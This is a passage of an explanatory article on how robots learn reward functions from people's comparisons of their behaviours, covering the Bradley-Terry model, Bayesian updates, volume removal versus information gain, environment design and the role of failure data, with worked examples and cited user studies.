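# Asking people to compare robot behaviours: how the choice and presentation of queries affect the teacher's effort and the learned reward

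## How a robot learns a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants. The robot shows the person, called the teacher, two or more of its own behaviours, and the teacher picks the best one or ranks them. Each question, together with the behaviours it shows, is called a preference query. Software turns a series of answers into a reward function, which gives every possible behaviour a number, higher for behaviours the teacher would like more. The robot can then look for the behaviour with the highest number. Researchers have applied the method to robot arms, simulated cars, exoskeletons and the gestures of small table-top robots.

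### Handing over a cup

When a robot arm hands a cup to someone sitting at a table, it is easy to specify that the cup should end up in the person's hand, but people differ in how they want the arm to move it: fast or slow, high or low, straight past a laptop or around it, level or slightly tilted. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 14 people teach a real JACO arm (a six-jointed arm made by Kinova) how to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon. Each handover lasted nine seconds. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulated a similar arm carrying a coffee cup past a person and a laptop.

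The teacher could score each handover out of ten, but Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, assume that people do not assign such scores reliably. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, though they report this from experience, without measurements. Comparisons can also make a reward easier to learn, which they tested with a program supplying the answers. On simulated robots, a reward trained to predict comparisons worked much better than one trained to predict scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, neither was consistently better.

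A robot can also learn from demonstrations, where the teacher steers the arm through a good handover and the robot works out what was good about it. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, give an arm with many joints as a typical case where people find this difficult. When Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, asked 15 people to steer a Fetch robot's arm from a keyboard, many struggled. Better controls would not solve a second problem, which is that people do not always want a robot to act as they do. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier driving research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. A teacher who is comparing behaviours only has to recognise the better one.

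The drawback of comparisons is that each answer carries little information. A choice between two trajectories can convey at most one bit, whereas a demonstration gives information about the whole style and timing of a movement. Much of the research therefore concerns which pair to show next.

### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is one complete robot behaviour, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. In the JACO handovers, each trajectory consisted of 50 joint positions spread over nine seconds. A segment is a short clip from a trajectory.

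A handful of answers is too few to learn a preference over raw joint positions, so designers first reduce each trajectory to a few features, or measured properties. In the simulated coffee task of Merker and colleagues, the relevant features were the gripper's horizontal distances to the person and the laptop, its height above the table, and how closely its vertical axis lined up with true vertical, which stands in for how upright the cup is. Designers can also have a neural network extract the features from recorded behaviours, as Dennler and colleagues did for the real arm.

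The usual reward is then a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + w_dΦ_d(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, Φ₁ to Φ_d are its features, and the reward weights w₁ to w_d determine how much each feature counts for or against a behaviour. A positive weight on distance from the person means that more distance is better. The linear form can still represent complex rewards, since the features themselves can be arbitrarily complicated. However, if the teacher cares about motor noise and no feature measures it, the learned reward cannot include it, however many comparisons the teacher answers.

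The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over all the weight vectors that might be the teacher's, rather than a single guess. When there were no earlier demonstrations, Bıyık and colleagues started with a uniform belief over every vector of length one or less. Capping the length doesn't affect how behaviours can be ranked, because doubling all the weights doesn't change which trajectory scores highest. The exact distribution soon becomes too complex to work with, so the software approximates it with a sample of candidate vectors (1,000 in Bıyık and Sadigh's work).

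### One answer, worked through

To learn from an answer, the robot needs a choice model: an assumed probability of each answer, given the teacher's reward. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. For two trajectories A and B it is

P(teacher picks A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the numerator shows that the probability depends only on the difference in reward. The teacher picks A half the time if the rewards are equal, about 73% of the time if A's reward is higher by 1, and about 95% if it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. For a query with more than two options, the sum in the denominator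 includes all of them. A ranking counts as a series of choices in which the teacher picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on.

Bayes' rule then converts the answer into a new belief:

new belief(w) ∝ P(answer | query, w) × old belief(w)

Each candidate weight vector gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted what the teacher just did, and the software then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

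Suppose a robot hands a person a cup, and each handover is described by two features, clearance from the person's body and levelness of the cup. Both are measured in standard deviations from an average handover, so 0 is average and 2 is unusually high. Handover A, with features (2, −1), stays far from the person but tips the cup. Handover B, with features (−1, 1), passes close to the person but keeps the cup level. Only two weight vectors are possible, one for a teacher who cares mostly about clearance and one for a teacher who cares only about a level cup. The two are equally likely before the teacher compares the handovers and picks A.

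| | Mostly clearance, w = (0.8, 0.6) | Level cup only, w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Reward of B | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Probability of picking A | 0.769 | 0.119 |
| Old belief | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Old belief × probability | 0.384 | 0.060 |
| New belief | 0.866 | 0.134 |

The teacher's choice of A raised the first candidate's probability from 50% to about 87%. Choosing B would have lowered it to 21%. Neither answer would rule out a candidate, because the model allows for teachers who sometimes choose the option they like less. If A and B had been identical, each answer would have had probability 0.5 under both candidates, so the teacher's choice would not have changed the candidates' probabilities.

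The result depends on how noisy the model takes the teacher to be. Many versions multiply the rewards by a constant, the rationality coefficient. If it were five in this example, the single answer would almost settle the question, while a value near zero would make the model treat every answer as almost random. Under plain Bradley-Terry, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward grows, but a bored teacher can press the wrong key even on the easiest question. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the new belief in the example from 0.866 to 0.825.

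The standard update also treats the teacher's answers as independent given the reward weights. If the teacher sees the same pair again and gives the same answer, the belief rises to about 98%. That is probably too high, because a teacher who misjudged the tilt of the cup the first time may well misjudge it again.

### The query loop and its two families

In each round, the robot chooses a query, shows it to the teacher, records the answer, updates its belief about the reward and decides whether to stop. In a typical version by Bıyık and colleagues, the software searches for the query that maximises the expected information about the reward weights minus a penalty for the teacher's effort. If even the best query scores below zero, the loop ends. Otherwise the robot asks it, updates its belief using Bayes' rule and searches again. Planning the best full sequence of questions in advance is computationally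 intractable, so robots choose one question or one small batch at a time.

In each round with the real JACO arm, the teacher saw three boxes on a screen, clicked a box to see its trajectory, and dragged the boxes into order from worst to best. A separate button showed the handover that scored highest under the current estimate.

Two families of methods run this loop, and both took their modern form in the summer of 2017. Sadigh and colleagues founded the Bayesian family with work they presented that July. Methods in this family maintain a belief over a few weights, as in the worked example. The team's software generated pairs of trajectories for a simulated car, choosing each pair so that the answer would eliminate as much of the space of possible weights as it could. It converged on the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries actively, and the team then ran a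 study with people. Bayesian methods usually need only tens of answers. In the Fetch study, each teacher gave one demonstration and then answered 15 queries.

Learning a reward from so few comparisons depends on there being few weights to find. Dennler and colleagues tested this in 2026 with scripted teachers, which are programs that answer from a known reward. Each teacher ranked four options 30 times. Choosing queries purely for information gave an average alignment (defined below, where 1 is perfect) of 0.93 with four features, 0.61 with 16 and 0.37 with 32.

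The second family replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Christiano and colleagues published its founding paper in June 2017. They credit the basic approach to Riad Akrour and others, who applied it in 2012 and 2014 to small problems with hand-coded features. The 2017 network instead takes in the robot's observations and actions directly. Training adjusts it to make the teacher's recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The method keeps no full belief about the reward, so it roughly gauges uncertainty by how much several separately trained networks disagree. As the network is trained, a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, practises behaviours that score highly under the current network, and new segments from that practice become the next queries.

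A network has far more parameters to learn than four weights, so it needs more answers. For eight simulated robot tasks, teachers compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long and answered 700 queries per task. The resulting robots nearly matched ones trained on the benchmark's own reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as a scripted teacher's to equally useful, except on one task, a four-legged walker, where they were more useful. These results are encouraging but rest on limited data. Each human result came from a single training run, and for two of the eight tasks the teacher was one of the paper's authors. Teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips took 900 answers and under an hour, again with the authors as teachers.

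Researchers still use both families, and the formulas have barely changed. The 2026 cup-carrying and handover studies use the same weighted sum and family of choice models.

### Measures of what the robot learned

Alignment compares the learned weights with the true ones by the angle between them:

alignment = (w · w*) / (‖w‖ ‖w*‖)

Here w* is the true weight vector and the vertical bars denote length. The value runs from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same direction). Because the robot has a belief over many candidate vectors and not one vector, studies have to average, and they do so in different ways. Dennler and colleagues average the alignment of every candidate, while Bıyık and Sadigh average the candidates first and then take the alignment of the mean. If the teacher in the worked example truly has weights (0.8, 0.6), the first method gives an alignment of 0.80 before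 the answer and 0.95 after, and the second gives 0.89 and 0.99. Comparing alignment figures from different papers is therefore risky.

Regret measures the consequence instead of the weights:

regret = R*(best trajectory under the true reward) − R*(trajectory chosen under the learned reward)

R* is the true reward in both terms. Suppose the robot can only perform A or B and has wrongly settled on "level cup only". It performs B, which is worth −0.2 to this teacher, instead of A, which is worth 1.0, so the regret is 1.2. If the robot can also perform a handover C that is both wide and level, with features (1.5, 1.5), both candidate weight vectors rate C highest. Regret then falls to zero, although the learned weights are still wrong and alignment stays at 0.6. One reason to report both measures is that regret can change while alignment stays the same.

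Normalised reward is a common measure when the learned reward is a neural network, which has no short list of weights to compare. It is the true reward a robot collects after training on the learned reward, divided by the true reward it collects after training on the true reward directly. A value of 1 means the robot does equally well either way. The value can exceed 1, as it did for the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues. With 1,400 scripted answers, they did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more credit for steps along the way.

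Accuracy on unseen comparisons is the share of queries held out of training for which the learned reward ranks the options in the same order as the teacher. Random guessing averages 50% when each query has two options.

Of these four, only accuracy can be used with an ordinary human teacher, because the others require the true reward, which researchers cannot observe in a person. Many results on learning quality therefore come from scripted teachers, or from benchmark tasks where people answer according to a written goal and the benchmark supplies the true score. In studies where people teach their own preferences, researchers often ask them to judge the final behaviour instead.

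### Measures of what it cost the teacher

The most common measure of effort is the number of queries, because it is easy to count and available even with scripted teachers. The second is time spent, which should include waiting for the next query as well as watching and deciding. NASA-TLX is a standard questionnaire on which people rate the workload they felt, with separate scales for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Ease ratings are simpler. In *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), teachers rated from 1 to 7, after every query, how much they agreed with the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me." The handover study used a longer ease-of-use scale once per teaching session.

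Asking fewer queries does not necessarily reduce the teacher's effort, though papers often treat it as if it does. Bıyık and Sadigh pointed out in 2018 that the number of queries a robot needs trades off directly against the time it takes to compute each one, because finding a better question requires a longer search, and the teacher has to wait for it. In the Fetch study, each query took about 45 seconds to generate, so 15 queries meant more than 11 minutes of waiting, on top of the time spent watching and judging. The teachers of Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per answer, so they could have given roughly 130 to 220 answers in 11 minutes, but the comparison is loose because they judged very short clips of simulated robots. Several Fetch teachers complained about the delay. The teachers did not rate one demonstration plus 15 queries as any easier than five demonstrations,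 although they preferred it overall and thought the resulting robot did the task better. Faster computers and better algorithms will have shortened the wait since 2020, but the number of queries still doesn't measure it.

Clip length also affects the teacher's effort. Watching three nine-second handovers once to rank them takes 27 seconds. Cutting trajectories into short segments let Christiano and colleagues collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work they built on, with less than ten times the human time. Clips can also be too short. Teachers in their study needed a while just to understand very brief clips. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly linearly with clip length, and the researchers chose the shortest length at which it did.

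The difficulty of the question also matters. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. It asks the teacher to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A reliable answer would halve the range, but the two movements look identical to a person, who has to answer anyway and may shift the robot's belief in the wrong direction.

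## Preparing the behaviours to be compared

A teacher's answer can only tell the robot about the ways in which the behaviours in a query differ. The gap in reward that drives the Bradley-Terry model can be written out feature by feature:

R(A) − R(B) = w₁[Φ₁(A) − Φ₁(B)] + … + w_d[Φ_d(A) − Φ_d(B)]

If behaviours A and B have the same value for a feature, that feature's weight has no effect on the teacher's answer. Suppose every handover the robot can show keeps the cup equally level. One teacher has weights of (0.8, 0.6) on clearance and levelness, and another has (0.8, −0.6) and so wants the cup tipped. Both teachers would answer every query with the same probabilities, so no choice of queries could distinguish them.

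In practice, a set of behaviours more often contains few useful contrasts than none. Merker and colleagues met this problem when a Franka arm carried a knife through a kitchen, past a stove and a cat, with a scripted teacher answering the queries. Their simulated trajectories pointed the knife in many directions, so many comparisons taught the robot where to aim the blade, and random queries worked about as well as carefully chosen ones. Trajectories that stayed clear of both the stove and the cat were much rarer, because the arm had little room to move sideways. When the robot's earlier training had neglected the cat, ten queries chosen in the standard way did not correct this, and the real arm still carried the knife too close to the cat. A method with a better starting belief did keep the knife away from it, so the shortage made the preference harder to learn but not impossible.

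### Stored, optimised and practised behaviours

Many studies prepare a bank of trajectories before the teacher arrives. For the simulated coffee task, Merker and colleagues picked 5,000 random pairs of start and goal positions, joined each pair with a direct path and bent every path in ten random ways, which gave 50,000 trajectories. Dennler and colleagues used smaller banks for their real robots, with 1,000 handovers for the JACO arm and 1,500 gestures for Blossom, a table-top robot that expresses emotions by moving its head. With a bank, choosing a query means searching a list, and designers can remove dangerous trajectories in advance. The main effort goes into building the bank. Bending paths at random is easy in simulation, but Dennler and colleagues name their reliance on an existing set of varied, successful behaviours as a primary limitation, since such sets are often difficult and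 costly to collect. Banks typically fail because they have gaps, like the one in the kitchen, that the robot cannot fill during the session.

The robot can instead generate new trajectories for each query, as Sadigh and colleagues did for a simulated car in 2017. It is then not limited to recorded trajectories, but the search is slow and can produce a mediocre pair. Dennler and colleagues timed a search for the four most informative points in an abstract feature space, with no robot motion to plan. The search took an average of 0.4 seconds with four features and 6.3 seconds with 32.

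Trajectories optimised only to be informative can also look absurd. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, show a driving query in which a car either crashes into another vehicle repeatedly or leaves the road and starts reversing. The answer says something about how the teacher weighs collisions against staying on the road, but very little about how that person likes to drive. Katz and colleagues therefore picked two weight vectors, wᵢ and wⱼ, from the robot's belief by maximising

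p(wᵢ) p(wⱼ) + μ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

The first term favours vectors that are likely under the belief, the second favours vectors that are far apart, and μ sets the balance. The software then computed the best trajectory for each vector and showed the teacher both. Each option was a sensible way to drive for someone with the matching preferences, but the software no longer searched directly for the most informative pair.

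The easiest source of behaviours to compare is the robot's own practice, which methods with a neural-network reward already include. A policy is the program that selects the robot's actions, and a rollout is a recording of what happens when it runs. Rollouts are typically too similar to one another, because a policy that has settled on one way of doing a task mostly produces small variations on it. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this approach in simulation with ten scripted teachers. The robot followed the best policy for its average belief and explored at random a quarter of the time. The correlation between learned and true rewards levelled off at around 0.6, and after roughly eight queries the rollouts no longer gave informative comparisons. This result doesn't transfer directly to neural-network rewards, because Tung and colleagues had adapted the approach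 to use a belief over a few reward weights.

### CRED: changing the scene as well as the behaviour

A fixed scene limits all of these sources. If every road on a delivery robot's map is paved or grassy, no pair of routes can show what the customer thinks of asphalt. CRED, short for Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design, searches over scenes and trajectories together:

1. The software draws candidate weight vectors from its current belief and keeps a smaller set that point in very different directions.
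2. It treats each candidate as if it were the teacher's true reward and computes the best trajectory for it in a given scene. This is the counterfactual part: one route is what the robot would do if the teacher hated asphalt, another what it would do if only distance mattered.
3. It scores every pair of these trajectories by information gain, the expected fall in its uncertainty about the reward, and keeps the best pair.
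4. It changes the scene and repeats the steps above. To decide which scene to try next, it fits a statistical model to the scores so far and favours scenes where the model predicts a high score or is very unsure. This technique, called Bayesian optimisation, suits searches in which each trial is expensive.
5. After a set number of scenes, it shows the teacher the highest-scoring pair, updates its belief from the answer and starts again.

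On a map where the shortest route is paved with something other than asphalt, the candidate that penalises asphalt and the candidate that counts only distance produce the same route, so comparing them is pointless. If CRED changes the shortest route to asphalt, only the candidate that penalises asphalt produces a detour. CRED moves the objects in a tabletop task where an arm carries coffee over fruit, a laptop, a phone and other belongings, and it changes the wind in a simulated moon-landing game.

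With scripted teachers, the final correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.998 in the landing game, 0.979 on the tabletop and 0.906 in navigation. Removing either the counterfactual step or the scene changes slowed learning or worsened the final result. Choosing scenes at random was also worse, except in navigation. There, random rollouts in random scenes were competitive, perhaps because they did not have to reach the goal and so covered a wider range of features.

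Tung and colleagues then ran a within-subjects study, in which each of 25 people from a university campus tried every method. Each participant answered six queries per task on the tabletop and navigation tasks. The two baselines were the current-policy method and random rollouts in random scenes. Participants saw each simulated trajectory as arrows drawn over a picture of the scene, and never watched a robot while teaching. The researchers told them to prefer trajectories that avoided passing over electronics in one task and avoided asphalt roads in the other, with a warning that grass might use more energy. This gave the researchers a true reward to compare against, but it means the study measured how well people could convey an assigned preference, not their own.

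| Median (interquartile range) | CRED | Random rollouts, random scenes | Current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, tabletop | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.75 (0.08) | 0.51 (0.88) |
| Reward correlation, navigation | 0.78 (0.25) | 0.57 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.59) |
| NASA-TLX workload (lower is better) | 1.83 (1.33) | 2.67 (1.92) | 2.33 (1.00) |
| Ease of choosing, 1 to 7 | 6.0 (1.75) | 4.5 (3.75) | 5.0 (2.00) |

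The interquartile range spans the middle half of the participants. CRED's advantage was statistically significant in every comparison except tabletop accuracy against random rollouts, where the medians are far apart but both methods had a few outliers. Tung and colleagues suspect that some participants did not follow the instructions.

The results are good evidence that queries can become both more informative and easier to answer. They are weaker evidence about the effect of changing the scene, because participants did not try the counterfactual step without a scene change. Random rollouts that wander past the goal are also a weak baseline for ease of choosing. Arrows show where a robot goes but convey its speed and smoothness poorly, so the study provides little evidence about preferences for those qualities. Tung and colleagues later ran the learned rewards on physical robots as a demonstration.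 They name the computing load as a limitation, since every scene needs its own search over trajectories.

### Features, and preferences that no feature measures

Even a perfect set of trajectories helps only if the robot's features capture the differences that the teacher sees. Most Bayesian studies use hand-made features. For driving, Katz and colleagues used four: closeness to a lane centre, speed, heading and distance from the other car. Such features are easy to interpret, and a designer can check the learned weights for mistakes, but they can be crude approximations of what people notice. In Merker and colleagues' kitchen, the stove feature measured the distance from the gripper to the centre of the cooktop. A person watching would judge by the stove's edge, but the stove is large, so the gripper could pass close to the edge while the feature recorded a comfortable distance.

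Dennler and colleagues extracted features from their JACO handovers with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each trajectory into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the trajectory from them. Four numbers per handover and six per Blossom gesture were enough for their study. An autoencoder needs no answers from the teacher. However, it learns features that help it reconstruct the trajectories in the bank, which may not be the features people care about, and the numbers have no obvious meaning.

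Katz and colleagues learned a feature from the teacher's answers instead. They kept the four hand-made features and added a fifth, the output of a small network whose inputs were the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the other car. Training adjusted the network and the weights together to predict the teacher's choices. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 queries about simulated driving, then 75 standard queries that the researchers held back for testing. The extra feature improved prediction for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-made features already predicted best. The hand-made features had therefore missed something for most drivers, but finding it took many more answers than a typical Bayesian session. The learned feature could also depend only on the network's four inputs.

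When a feature is missing, the robot fails to learn one preference and can also draw wrong conclusions about others. In the earlier cup example, suppose the teacher picked handover A only because its motors were quieter. The robot has no noise feature, so it would still raise the probability of "mostly clearance" from 50% to 87%. If quiet handovers also tend to be distant ones, further answers will make the robot more confident in the wrong explanation. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that tracking uncertainty does not solve this. The robot's probabilities show only how likely each candidate reward is relative to the others, and they add up to one even if every candidate is wrong.

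In their remedy, the robot estimates how well any of its candidates explains what the person did, and learns less when none explains it well. An earlier version, in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), significantly reduced unintended learning when people's corrections had nothing to do with the robot's features, but it did not teach the robot the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot that cannot explain a person's input asks for a "feature trace". The person guides the arm from where the missing feature is strong to where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it, and the robot learns the new feature from the movement.

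This work used demonstrations and physical corrections and may not carry over easily to comparisons. A push on a robot's arm has a direction and a size, so it can be plainly inconsistent with every known feature. A choice between two options has no direction or size, and under the Bradley-Terry model any single answer could be an ordinary mistake. The robot would probably need a long series of badly predicted answers to detect that a feature might be missing.

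### Including behaviour that people would reject

A set of trajectories can also vary along the right feature but only within its acceptable range. If every handover in a bank stays at least 30 centimetres from the person, the teacher's answers may show that more distance is better, but they give no direct evidence of how bad it would be to come within five centimetres. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that this kind of omission is now widespread in the data used to train general-purpose reward models, which are large networks that score a robot's progress from a video and an instruction. Public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations because they are mainly used to teach robots by imitation, and curators filter out the failures. A model trained on them learns to reward signs of progress that usually accompany success, but it has little chance to learn what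 makes a person reject an otherwise promising attempt.

They tested three such models on 723 tasks that real robots had attempted two to six times each, with people scoring the attempts. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts as the people did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was in the low to mid 60s (%) for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and 52% to 62% for tool use. All three models gave high rewards to a video in which a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl that the robot had been instructed to avoid.

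The decline alone does not establish the cause, because harder tasks might lower accuracy regardless of the training data. Tian and colleagues therefore gave one of the models examples of failure. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on the simplest tasks, and adding frame-by-frame scores for the failures improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the benefit could be smaller on an unfamiliar task.

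*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly by training the same model with and without failures. It measures how well the model's scores order failed and successful attempts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and around 0 for a random one. In simulation, adding 1,929 failed trajectories to 1,709 successful ones raised tau from 0.74 to 0.92. In a larger version of the experiment, tested on newly collected recordings from three institutions, tau rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Some of the gain may come from having more data. No teacher compared these trajectories. The software ranked every success above a failure at the same task, which doesn't show which of two successes a person would prefer.

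Neither experiment involved a small weighted-sum reward, but Merker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to preference queries. They note that running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm is unsafe, and that a safety filter would leave the teacher seeing only acceptable behaviour, so they showed their queries in simulation. Tian and colleagues accept that deliberately collecting failures on hardware is slow and can be dangerous, and that someone must reset the scene for every attempt. They mainly ask laboratories and companies to stop discarding the failures that already happen during testing and routine use. They also want better simulated failures, though they doubt that these can replace real ones. For instance, some training methods create failures by playing successful videos backwards, which cannot faithfully reproduce the mistakes robots make when they react to their surroundings.

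Tian and colleagues argue that bad examples are needed even if a reward model outputs its uncertainty, because it is extremely hard to work out from good behaviour alone how often the model rates bad behaviour as good. Explicit rules, such as "never touch the bowl", need less data and are easier to debug. Tian and colleagues regard them as a possible complement, but note that such rules have been hard to extend to everything that can go wrong outside a laboratory.

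The car that rammed other traffic also behaved badly, but its behaviour made a poor query. Tian and colleagues consider failures most informative when they are unsafe or clearly unwanted but still look like progress. For the cup, a handover that arrives upright and on time but passes a few centimetres from the person's face would be more informative than one that throws the cup across the room.

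## Choosing the most informative pair the teacher can answer

A bank of 1,000 trajectories contains almost half a million pairs, so the robot needs a rule for choosing which pair to show next. Most Bayesian methods score each pair by how much the answer should reveal about the reward, then show the pair with the highest score. The two main scoring rules are volume removal and information gain. Volume removal favours pairs where the robot can't predict the answer. Information gain also requires the answer to be clear to the teacher.

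### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues used volume removal in their 2017 driving work. The robot's belief b(w) can be pictured as a heap of sand spread over all the possible weight vectors, with a total volume of one. An answer q to query Q multiplies the height of the heap at each w by P(q | Q, w), the probability that a teacher with those weights would give that answer. The heap shrinks, and the lost sand is the volume removed:

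volume removed by q = ∫ [b(w) − b(w) P(q | Q, w)] dw = 1 − P̄(q)

P̄(q) is the average of P(q | Q, w) over the belief, or in other words the robot's forecast of how likely the answer is. Surprising answers remove the most volume. The robot has to choose its query before the teacher answers, so it averages over the possible answers and weights each one by its forecast:

expected volume removed = Σ_q P̄(q) [1 − P̄(q)] = 1 − Σ_q P̄(q)²

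With a sample of M candidate weight vectors standing in for the belief, the software looks for the query that minimises

Σ_q [Σ_i P(q | Q, wᵢ)]²

This puts queries in the same order, since the sampled version differs only by constants.

The forecasts for a query with K options add up to one, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal 1/K. No query can therefore score more than 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for a pair. Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that a query made of identical trajectories reaches this maximum. A teacher who sees the same handover twice will pick each copy half the time, whatever their reward, so both forecasts are 0.5. The answer gives no information about the reward, because it halves every candidate's probability and rescaling then restores the original values. Volume removal measures the loss before rescaling, so halving every candidate's probability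 scores the same as eliminating half the candidates.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the search, because the software usually stops at a query that scores higher than similar queries but not highest overall, and that query is often more informative than the highest-scoring one. Letting the teacher answer "about equal" also stops identical pairs from scoring highest.

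Nearly identical pairs can also cause trouble. In the plate-reaching example, volume removal gives the top score to a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second because that choice splits the possible speeds in half. A choice between 2.5 and 7.5 splits them at the same point and gets the same score, but people could answer it.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed using information gain instead, a measure that researchers had long used in other kinds of active learning. It relies on entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is

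h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when the options are equally likely and 0 when the choice is certain. The information gain of a query is the robot's current uncertainty about the weights minus the uncertainty it expects to have after the answer:

gain = H(w) − E_q[H(w | q, Q)] = E[log₂ P(w | q, Q) − log₂ b(w)]

By Bayes' rule, the ratio of a candidate's new probability to its old one equals P(q | Q, w) / P̄(q). Substituting this gives a more useful form:

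gain = E[log₂ P(q | Q, w) − log₂ P̄(q)] = H(q | Q) − E_w[H(q | Q, w)]

H(q | Q) is the robot's uncertainty about what the teacher will answer. The term after the minus sign is the teacher's own uncertainty, averaged over the teachers that the robot considers possible. A good query is one where the robot can't predict the answer but any particular teacher would be sure of it. With M sampled candidates, the software computes

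gain ≈ (1/M) Σ_q Σ_i P(q | Q, wᵢ) log₂[M P(q | Q, wᵢ) / Σ_j P(q | Q, wⱼ)]

which takes about as much work as volume removal.

Suppose the robot has four equally likely candidates for the teacher's reward and can ask one of three queries. With query A, the teacher would pick each option 50% of the time under all four rewards. With query B, the teacher would pick the left option 95% of the time under two of the rewards and the right option 95% of the time under the other two. With query C, the teacher would pick the left option 95% of the time under all four.

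| | Query A | Query B | Query C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's forecast (left / right) | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.05 |
| Expected volume removed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| Robot's uncertainty about the answer | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Teacher's own uncertainty | 1.00 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits | 0 bits |

Volume removal scores A and B equally because it uses only the forecast, while information gain is higher for B. If the teacher answers "left" to B, two candidates rise from 25% to 47.5% each and the others fall to 2.5% each. This lowers the entropy of the belief from 2 bits to 1.29, which matches B's information gain. Query C is easy but useless, because everyone would answer it the same way.

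The two pairs of speeds also differ in expected information gain. If the teacher's reward drops by 1 for every metre per second away from their preferred speed, the expected gain under the Bradley-Terry model is about 0.007 bits for the choice between 4.9 and 5.1, and about 0.74 bits for the choice between 2.5 and 7.5.

Neither rule guarantees fast learning. The 2019 paper claimed that picking one query at a time by information gain comes provably close to the best possible sequence, but Bıyık and colleagues dropped the claim from their 2020 journal article. The proof needed adaptive submodularity, which roughly means that a question never becomes more valuable after other questions have been answered. Information gain lacks this property. Volume removal has a similar guarantee, but only for volume before rescaling, so it doesn't mean much for learning. The case for information gain is therefore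 mostly empirical. Researchers still use it, including Merker and colleagues in 2026.

### Testing the two rules with people and a Fetch robot

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the rules in simulation on four tasks: an abstract control problem, driving near another car, tossing a capsule into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a Fetch arm. For each task, they drew 100 random rewards and had scripted teachers answer the queries. Both rules chose from the same 500,000 random pairs. Alignment rose faster with information gain on every task, and the scripted teachers gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Alignment also rose faster with information gain on the three tasks they retested with freely generated trajectories. However, these results can't show whether a person would find the questions easier, because the scripted teachers' mistakes follow the same choice model that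 the selection rule uses.

The team then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. To encourage consistent answers, participants first ranked the features, which the researchers described in plain language. They then answered 30 queries per task, half from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one. After each query, they rated how easy the choice was and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

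Participants rated the information-gain queries as easier on all three tasks, including the one with the real Fetch robot (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, but this difference was statistically significant only in the two simulations. After the driving and tossing tasks, they watched the best trajectory under each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left this comparison out for the Fetch because computing its best trajectories would have taken too long, so the Fetch results don't show whether information gain led to a better reward.

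The Fetch task given to participants was also simpler than the one used in simulation. The researchers removed average speed from the features and had the arm move directly to its final position, so people had fewer differences to notice.

The study's main weakness is its baseline, volume removal, which tends to produce pairs that people can't tell apart. Participants never saw random pairs, and in the simulations information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random queries did. Much of the improvement in ease may therefore have come from avoiding volume removal's flaw. The comparison still mattered for practice because volume removal was a standard method at the time. When the same group used it in their other Fetch study, one teacher complained that it was tricky to work out what they were being asked.

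### Mini-golf with a reward that isn't a weighted sum

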